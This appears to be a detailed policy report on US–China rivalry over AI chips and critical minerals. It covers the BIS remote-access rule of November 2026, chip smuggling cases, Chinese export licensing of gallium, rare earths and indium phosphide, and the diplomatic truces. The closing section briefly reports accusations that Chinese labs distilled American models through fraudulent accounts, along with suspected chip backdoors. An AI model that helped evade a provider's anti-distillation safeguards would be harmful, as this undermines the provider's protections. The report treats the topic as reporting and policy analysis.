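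The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed with the company to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given one rationale in July, saying that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them hooked on American technology, but not its best chips.

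BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the H200 decision into law in January 2026. BIS would now review each licence application for the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, instead of presuming that it should refuse. The conditions include testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume American customers buy. Exporters must also identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026), so BIS was already worried about remote use of the chips.

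The government also takes 25 per cent, as Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. It collects this share as an import tariff because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them to the United States for the required tests, and the tariff is due when they arrive, before they go on to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the licence rule use the same performance thresholds.

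Officials described the H200 as an older chip, and it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell series. But its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had thought too dangerous to sell nine months earlier. By July 2026 four large Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the telecom manufacturer ZTE. Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, adds that Blackwell chips remained off limits and that Beijing had the final say on purchases. In 2018 an American ban had stopped ZTE's main business within weeks, until Trump let the company pay a fine and resume.

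### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, when few people thought of computing power as a strategic good. Data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere could therefore legally buy American chips and let Chinese AI companies train models on them. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that an American agency was mapping these arrangements in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, drew attention to them.

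The resulting rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them on to another country or transfers them within a country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

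The licence requirement thus applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, says remote access itself now counts as an export. This fairly describes the rule's effect but not its mechanism. According to Wiley, the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without abolishing it. If a data centre owner buys chips for other customers and, after they arrive, starts to serve a Chinese company on a large scale, that change of use also requires a licence.

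Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) finds some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The law firm advises companies that sell to data centres and cloud providers, so it may favour them, but the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give its objection some support.

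Under the rule, BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use to choose what customers see, so ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could presumably keep using foreign data centres to run them.

"Significant" has an exact meaning in the rule. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both give the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the scores of the chips in question. With H100s at about 15,800 each, the sum is

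12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. A newer chip uses up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit comes to roughly 330 of them.

DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A cluster of 760 H800s would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same. A company that stays under the threshold could therefore repeat a leading Chinese training run of late 2024, though without the many experiments that came before it, but leading models now need far more computing.

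The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work over a network, so a company can't stay exempt by dividing one large cluster among twenty buildings. It might be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, but that would suit answering users' questions much better than training a single model, which requires chips to exchange results constantly. The rule should therefore restrict training more than everyday use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis likewise thinks Chinese labs may train at home and run the finished models abroad.

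The second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. So an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

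A third part makes it harder for foreign chip plants to accept advanced designs from customers in restricted countries. The concern had a precedent in 2024, when researchers found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had made very large numbers of these chips for another Chinese company without knowing where they would end up.

The United States could impose these controls without approval from a CoCom-style committee. BIS instead threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and further licence requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS also used a procedure that let the rule take effect before the public could comment. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A specialist at the Council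 on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this before. BIS may have wanted readers to know that the rule was not its idea.

The controls also harm countries outside the rivalry. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a booming data centre industry that now faces tighter limits because Chinese firms had used it. Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the American measures to reduce demand for computing in existing and planned data centres. Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

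### Smuggling and the Megaspeed listing

Some restricted chips also reach China itself. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes a case from Taiwanese indictments in which smugglers sent 64 servers through Japan. The smugglers were evidently careless with the paperwork, and the authorities caught 56 of the servers because of it. The other eight got through. In total, 74 servers reached China, at $4 million to $5 million each, or hundreds of millions of dollars altogether.

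Nobody knows the full extent of the trade because little of it can be observed directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI, data from SemiAnalysis show that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates cover different periods, and the larger one may include chips that arrived in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

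The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company from Singapore. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 because they suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates in Southeast Asia on the Entity List only on 24 November 2026, five days after the new rule took effect.

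Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A headline next to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* put the related chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. Both figures could be right, since some of the chips Megaspeed bought may not have gone to China.

BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on the same day. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Its denial may be compatible with the facts that worried BIS. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix, another listed firm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If those chips stayed in Johor, Alibaba was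 renting them, not smuggling them, and the old BIS opinions appeared to allow renting. BIS can list a company because it sees a risk to national security, so it didn't have to prove that any chip had entered China.

Singapore is investigating Megaspeed separately. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips had passed through Singapore, and that its concern was whether anyone had broken Singaporean law. Like CoCom's embargo, the American controls are weak wherever the local government doesn't enforce them.

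### What Chinese developers have lost so far

The most direct evidence of the rule's consequences comes from a Reuters report that The Business Times carried a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI, a Beijing developer on the Entity List since January 2025, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. People familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

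Neither case yet shows a delay caused by the rule. One source blamed Z.AI's delay so far partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, the subject of a separate dispute. Moonshot's figure assumes a complete cut-off, while the rule allows licences and rentals below the threshold. The sources were also anonymous, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame the American government.

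A rough calculation shows what six months could mean. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task that leading models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures the length by the time a skilled person would need, mostly for software work. Six months contain 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7, doublings, so a developer that falls six months further behind could expect its models to manage tasks only about a third as long:

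2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

This is only a guide to the order of magnitude. METR's trend describes the best models, and Chinese developers may not progress at the same speed. The trend could also speed up or slow down, and a score on software tasks doesn't translate directly into economic or military strength.

The arithmetic also equates a longer interval between models with a longer lag. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and if it releases one every twelve months, the average is six. The average loss is therefore three months, or a factor of about 1.8, and it reaches the full 3.2 only just before the late model appears. But if a lack of chips also makes each new model weaker than it would have been, the loss is greater than the delay alone would cause.

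The rule has affected the market sooner than it has affected AI models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, though a delayed contract may only be waiting for a licence. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, the rule will have slowed Chinese developers and also moved some of their computing power to American ones.

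Z.AI has meanwhile tried to get better performance from limited computing power. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. This is a company's claim about its own product, but DeepSeek's work with the H800 is a reason to take it seriously.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

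The best argument that the controls work is how few AI chips China makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's entire output would have about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. He expected Huawei's production to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

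These forecasts date from 2025, and McGuire favours strict controls, so they are weaker evidence than a count of chips delivered in 2026 would be. But the reasons behind them still apply. China cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it has had trouble making enough high-bandwidth memory. If SemiAnalysis's figure is right, the smuggled chips would also rival a year of Huawei's planned production, which would be evidence against the idea that Chinese chips have made American ones unnecessary.

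Chinese developers have described the chip shortage as real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical trouble, and gone back to Nvidia's. According to ChinaTechNews, Alibaba expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, and is counting on its own chips to soften the long-term effect of the rental limits.

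Opponents of the controls, above all Nvidia, reply that scarcity has created the industry that will replace American suppliers. The mechanism is plausible. Before 2019, a Chinese phone or cloud company had little reason to buy an inferior local chip. Once it couldn't rely on foreign ones, it became a customer of Huawei and SMIC, whose engineers learned from each order. Developers who had written programs only for Nvidia's chips also began to adapt them to Huawei's.

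This argument explains demand better than supply. China had been trying to build its own chip industry well before the Huawei listing, setting up a national investment fund in 2014 and publishing ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to cooperate with that plan. But their willingness doesn't make SMIC's old machines any faster, so controls on chipmaking equipment work against the incentive that controls on chips create. If Washington banned only the chips and kept allowing sales of the machines, it might well speed up the development of China's chip industry.

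Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia has still grown very quickly, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could deliver. The near-term cost to American industry has therefore been smaller than the value of the lost sales. The long-term cost depends on whether Chinese chips become good enough to compete in third countries, perhaps in the Southeast Asian data centres that now need American permission.

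By switching between banning and selling chips, Washington may have incurred some of the disadvantages of both policies. Chinese companies that saw the H20 banned in April and allowed again in July had reason to buy as many as they could while sales lasted and to prepare for the next ban. Selling the H200 gives China more computing power now, but it can create the dependence that Lutnick hoped for only if buyers trust that sales will continue. Beijing has no reason to trust this, and it has its own ways of discouraging purchases.

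Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. This gap does not settle whether the controls work, because supporters can point out that China has not caught up, and opponents that four years of controls have not left it far behind.

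Neither reading accounts for what would have happened otherwise. For most of this period Chinese developers could buy slightly weakened chips, rent the best ones abroad and learn from the answers of American models, so the gap mainly reflects controls with large loopholes. It also doesn't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which a chip shortage would affect first. Models released before the rental rule can't show the effect of restricting rentals. The first real evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when data centres with Chinese customers must have a licence, and much will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

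## China's countermeasures: minerals, market access and investigations

China could not answer the American chip controls with chip controls of its own, because hardly anyone abroad depends on Chinese AI chips. But it refines most of the world's supply of several minor metals that chip plants and weapons makers need, and American chip companies want to sell in its market. Since 2019 the Chinese government has written laws that let it openly withhold the metals or access to its market.

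### Laws modelled on American ones

Before then, China usually retaliated without admitting it. It never formally announced its halt to rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. It did publish export quotas on rare earths, but the United States, the EU and Japan challenged them at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014. Export licences that cite national security are harder to challenge, because trade law makes an exception for security.

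In May 2019, two weeks after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, China's Ministry of Commerce announced an "unreliable entity list". Foreign companies on it can lose the right to trade with China or invest there. The ministry first used the list in February 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon, which sell weapons to Taiwan but almost nothing to China. It did more harm in March 2025, when it banned the American company Illumina from exporting its gene sequencers to China.

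The Export Control Law of December 2020 lets the ministry require licences for dual-use goods and allows China to respond in kind to countries that abuse export controls against it. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 allows the government to freeze the assets of people and organisations that help impose sanctions on China, and to ban deals with them. It also forbids companies to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A multinational that obeys an American sanction may therefore break Chinese law, which puts it in much the same position as Dresser France during the 1982 pipeline dispute.

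### How a licence becomes pressure

Only the exporter in China, not the foreign buyer, can apply for a licence to export a controlled mineral. The exporter applies through its provincial commerce office and attaches the contract, a technical description of the goods, and a certificate in which the buyer names the final user and the purpose. The commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide once it accepts the file as complete, but the most sensitive cases go to the State Council, China's cabinet. A licence for a single buyer lasts at most a year, and a general licence at most three, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*.

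In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce was asking buyers of rare earths for production details and confidential customer information. The government learns from each application which foreign factories need a material, how much they use and what they make from it. It can therefore use licensing to monitor foreign manufacturers as well as to deny them supplies, as states can with the financial hubs that Farrell and Newman studied.

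The ministry rarely has to refuse a licence, because a delay can have the same effect. A factory with four weeks of stock will stop if the licence takes nine weeks, and its government can't easily protest when no licence has been refused. Officials can also speed up approvals when trade talks go well. Deliberate delay is hard to prove, because an office that suddenly receives thousands of applications will be slow anyway. Such a backlog probably caused some of the delays in the first months of the rare earth controls.

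### From gallium to the Busan truce

Each of the main mineral controls followed an American or allied measure, usually within days.

| Date | Chinese control | What came just before | Prices outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on sales of chipmaking machines | Germanium: just over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023, nearly $5,000 by September 2025 |
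| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | American controls on high-bandwidth memory, one day earlier | Antimony: about $12,000 a tonne in January 2024, $39,000 just before the ban |
| February 2025 | Licences for indium phosphide, tungsten and other materials | A 10 per cent American tariff, the same day | Indium phosphide: about $1,400 a wafer before, $5,000 by June 2026 |
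| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, two days earlier | Terbium: $965 a kilogram before, $3,000 a month later |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods that contain them | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries, ten days earlier | China suspended most of it before it took effect |

Gallium and germanium are used in fast chips, infrared lenses and optical fibre, and China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. In July 2023 it exported about 5 tonnes of gallium and 9 tonnes of germanium products. In August it exported none, because no exporter had a licence yet. Sales to other countries resumed that autumn, but Chinese customs data show no shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. The December 2024 ban on exports to the United States therefore mostly formalised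 a halt that the licensing office had already imposed.

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that, under the ban, China would not in principle permit these exports to the United States. In the full notice, on the Guangxi news site Gxnews (2026), China also threatens legal action against anyone in any country who passes the Chinese materials on to American users. Traders evidently took the risk, since Reuters found in 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in five months, more than in nearly all of the previous three years combined.

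The rare earth controls of April 2025 were much more effective, because carmakers use many rare earth magnets and keep few in stock. China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. After American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, the United States lifted a recent ban on selling chip design software to China, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there was part of the deal on magnets. By August China was exporting more than 6,000 tonnes of magnets a month again.

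In October 2025 China adopted its own version of the American foreign direct product rule. Certain goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, a far lower threshold than the usual American one. The commerce ministry would decide case by case whether to license materials for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Hardly any manufacturer could trace its suppliers well enough to comply. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff.

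In Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States lowered one of its tariffs and suspended the rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries.

Much of the licensing system stayed in force under the truce. Exporters still need individual licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The ban on sales to the American military also stayed in place. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six suspended notices, which do not include the February 2025 controls on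 indium phosphide.

### Investigations and the chips China would not buy

Regulators can also pressure companies that need the Chinese market. In May 2023 China's internet regulator said that products from the American memory maker Micron posed serious security risks, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. It published no technical evidence. Micron had earned about a tenth of its revenue in mainland China the year before.

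In December 2024, a week after the new American memory controls, China's competition regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia. The investigation concerned promises Nvidia made in 2020 to win approval for buying the networking company Mellanox, including a promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls had since made some of that supply illegal, so Nvidia could face a penalty in China for obeying American law. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during trade talks between the two governments in Madrid. In October, the day after the new rare earth controls, it opened a case against Qualcomm for failing to report the purchase of a small Israeli company. After Busan, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

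The cases may have had some legal merit, since Qualcomm admitted that it had not reported its purchase. But the timing suggests that the regulators either waited for a useful moment or acted on instructions.

China has also discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. Lutnick's remark about keeping Chinese developers hooked had offended senior officials, according to the Financial Times. In September the newspaper reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had been told to block the H200, although Beijing later approved purchases by selected companies.

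China's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips are an odd form of retaliation because, although they reduce Nvidia's sales, they also deprive Chinese developers of computing power, as the American controls were meant to do. A better explanation is that Beijing wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other local chipmakers, and made exceptions for developers that could not manage without American chips. Officials also said they feared that Nvidia's H20 chip contained backdoors.

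### Indium phosphide, from the licensing office to the data centre

The clearest case of a Chinese mineral control affecting AI hardware is China's restriction of indium phosphide exports. Chen and Mo (2026) reported for Reuters, in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, that in early May 2026 Coherent, an American maker of optical components, warned investors of a shortage of the material. A week later Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, flew to China with Trump's business delegation, partly to complain about delayed export licences.

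The chips in an AI data centre exchange data as light through glass fibres. At each end of a fibre, a small module turns electrical signals into light and back. Silicon emits light poorly, so manufacturers grow the modules' lasers on thin discs, or substrates, of indium phosphide. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) states that more than half of the optical chips in fast modules need these substrates. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a module that carries 800 gigabits per second usually has four channels and the faster next generation has eight, each with its own laser and detector, so the amount of indium phosphide per module nearly doubles.

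Sumitomo Electric of Japan and AXT, an American company that does most of its manufacturing in China, together make almost 80 per cent of the substrates. AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits in June 2025, four months after the controls began, and a year later it still had a large backlog. American ownership did not exempt AXT from the controls, because its goods were exported from China. Chen and Mo found that the average price of a six-inch wafer had risen by 250 per cent to $5,000, which implies a price of about $1,400 before the controls.

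Demand from AI data centres would probably have caused a shortage of indium phosphide even without the Chinese controls, but the controls made it worse and allowed Beijing to influence which buyers suffered most. Han (2026) reported in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that China began approving a new batch of exports in late May 2026, about two weeks after the summit that Anderson attended. The shortage continued, and in July the laser maker Lumentum was still about 30 per cent short of what its customers wanted, James (2026) reported in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, described supply as tight in late November. Sumitomo, however, said the controls had not affected its production at all.

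Coherent kept growing despite the indium phosphide shortage. In the week of its warning, Coherent (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $1.81 billion, 21 per cent more than a year earlier. It presumably would have sold more without the shortage. Nobody has published an estimate of how many data centres opened late because of the shortage, and builders were also waiting for memory chips and electricity.

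Some buyers tried to reduce their dependence on China. Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027, while the Taiwanese company LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo. But Coherent also paid AXT $22.3 million in advance to reserve capacity, according to *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026). In November it signed a letter of intent to buy at least $601 million of substrates from a Chinese manufacturer, Guangdong Xianrui, for its factories in Switzerland and Sweden from 2027 to 2029. Yicai Global noted that it was the second such agreement in a week between a Chinese supplier and a foreign optics company.

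At least in the short run, the controls therefore also brought Chinese manufacturers large orders that might otherwise have gone to AXT. The deliveries will still need licences from the ministry.

### August to December 2026

The truce did not cover everything. On 5 August 2026 China announced several measures against what it called repeated American restrictions since Busan, mostly by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes them:

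- The ministry banned six American organisations from dealings with anyone in China, because they had supported American sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.
- Exports of drones, key drone components and related technology to the United States now need case-by-case approval.
- The government opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
- American certification agencies may no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certificate.

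Several of these measures closely resemble the American ones, which had targeted drones, testing laboratories and consumer routers, among other things. A response of the same kind and size is easier to present as fair, and the other side can see what it would have to withdraw. China's measures also did not cover minerals or AI chips, and the ministry called them "overall restrained".

The American data centre rule was more serious because it threatened the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November, a week after China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January 2027. On 17 November, China's Ministry of Commerce said the country would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*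 (2026) reported. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Stan also cites Bloomberg's account of an unwritten bargain behind the truce, under which Washington would hold off on new technology controls while China kept minerals flowing. Each side could accuse the other of breaking it, China because of the new chip curbs and the United States because, American officials complained, magnets were arriving too slowly.

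Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Both were friendly in public. Trump praised a new Board of Trade that had first met six days earlier, but the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) adds that the talks changed no tariffs.

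On 24 November China extended the suspension of the minerals ban, though only to 27 January 2027. The same day, BIS put Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent for China, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By early December China had apparently not announced a specific countermeasure to the data centre rule.

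Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Goodwill may be part of the explanation, but the first suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months. Beijing kept the threat of export controls available for the negotiations over the truce, which expires on 10 January. It also had reason to wait to see how strictly BIS would apply the rule.

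### Did the threat of retaliation deter Washington?

In June 2026 Reuters reported that an American interagency committee had in 2025 approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration had not added them, out of concern about escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' sources (summarised in Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

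The delay looks like deterrence. US officials had learned in 2025 how quickly a shortage of magnets could stop a car factory. A lack of evidence or legal authority can't easily explain the delay, because the officials responsible had already decided that the companies were a security risk.

The delay has other possible explanations. Trump wanted China to buy more American farm goods and was planning several meetings with Xi, so he may have held back to gain something rather than out of fear. Listing DeepSeek would also have achieved little, because the country-wide chip controls already covered it. CXMT was a bigger target, but memory chips were scarce in 2026, and cutting off a large manufacturer could have raised prices for American buyers too. The sources were also anonymous, and officials who favoured the listings had a reason to portray the delay as weakness.

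The deals of 2025 are better evidence. When magnet exports collapsed, the United States lifted its ban on chip design software. In Busan it suspended a month-old export rule. It made both concessions publicly, in return for Chinese steps on minerals.

But the effect was limited. In October 2026 the United States barred its federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The same week, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to a former Google engineer. The data centre rule, which followed in November, may well hurt Chinese AI developers more than the listings would have. Chinese pressure seems to have made Washington drop or postpone the measures it valued least, while it went ahead with one it considered important. The new rule also came only about five months after the Reuters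 report, so the deterrent effect may have been wearing off.

### How long minerals can serve as a weapon

The immediate economic damage from losing these metals can be small. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Factories use so little of either metal that most can pay several times the old price. A shortage does serious harm only if buyers can't obtain the material at any price, or if the lack of a cheap part delays production of an expensive product, as a lack of magnets did at Ford.

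Stockpiles can cover a temporary gap. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a reserve of critical minerals worth about $12 billion, financed mostly by a government loan. Carmakers can also use motors without rare earth magnets, as BMW already does in some models, but the indium phosphide in lasers for optical fibre has no comparable substitute.

New supply takes longer, and the main obstacle is often low prices. Many countries could produce gallium, because it is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, but Chinese producers made it so cheaply that others stopped. A new plant might also have to close if China ended its controls and prices collapsed. The Pentagon therefore guaranteed the American rare earths company MP Materials a minimum price in July 2025, nearly twice the market price at the time. In May 2025, Lynas, the target of the DRAGONBRIDGE accounts, became the first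 company to produce dysprosium commercially outside China when it began production in Malaysia.

Using the controls also hurts China. Its exporters lose sales, and its manufacturers may suffer when foreign partners run short of materials. Chinese companies assemble a large share of the world's optical modules, partly with laser chips that American and Japanese suppliers make using indium phosphide. Zhou describes China as choking this industry while also suffering from the effects.

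Japan spent about a decade reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths and only partly succeeded. Western governments are now spending far more, and a new indium phosphide plant takes only two to three years, so China's hold on that material could weaken before the end of the decade. China's advantage in minerals depends mainly on low costs and existing refineries, which are easier to reproduce than the most advanced chip-printing machines. Beijing therefore has a reason to use this leverage while it lasts, but each use encourages buyers to finance another supplier. Suspending restrictions for short periods keeps the threat in place without cutting anyone off, but a two-month suspension may not reassure manufacturers who have to plan ten years ahead.

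## Accusations of AI theft and of hidden backdoors

Making a public accusation hurts a state much less than withholding a mineral hurts China, which loses exports whenever it does so. An accusation can help justify a sanction. To put a company on the Entity List, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company threatens American interests, so an official record of misconduct is useful. An accusation can also rally allies, whose governments need something to tell their own companies and voters. It can warn firms what to look out for, and it can hurt a rival's product, because a buyer who hears that a chip may contain a hidden switch can choose another chip without waiting for proof. Some accusations are aimed mostly at a domestic audience. A false accusation can serve all of these purposes except warning firms, which is useful only if the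 threat is real.

American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of copying American AI models through distillation. China has accused Nvidia of selling chips that might contain backdoors, hidden ways to access or control them. It has also accused the US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, of hacking the institute that keeps China's official time.

### The distillation dispute

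The suspicion dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026).

The companies gave more detail a year later. In a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had hidden behind intermediary services. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the letter. On 23 February Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused three companies of distilling its models in *Detecting and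 preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believed it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and reasoning |
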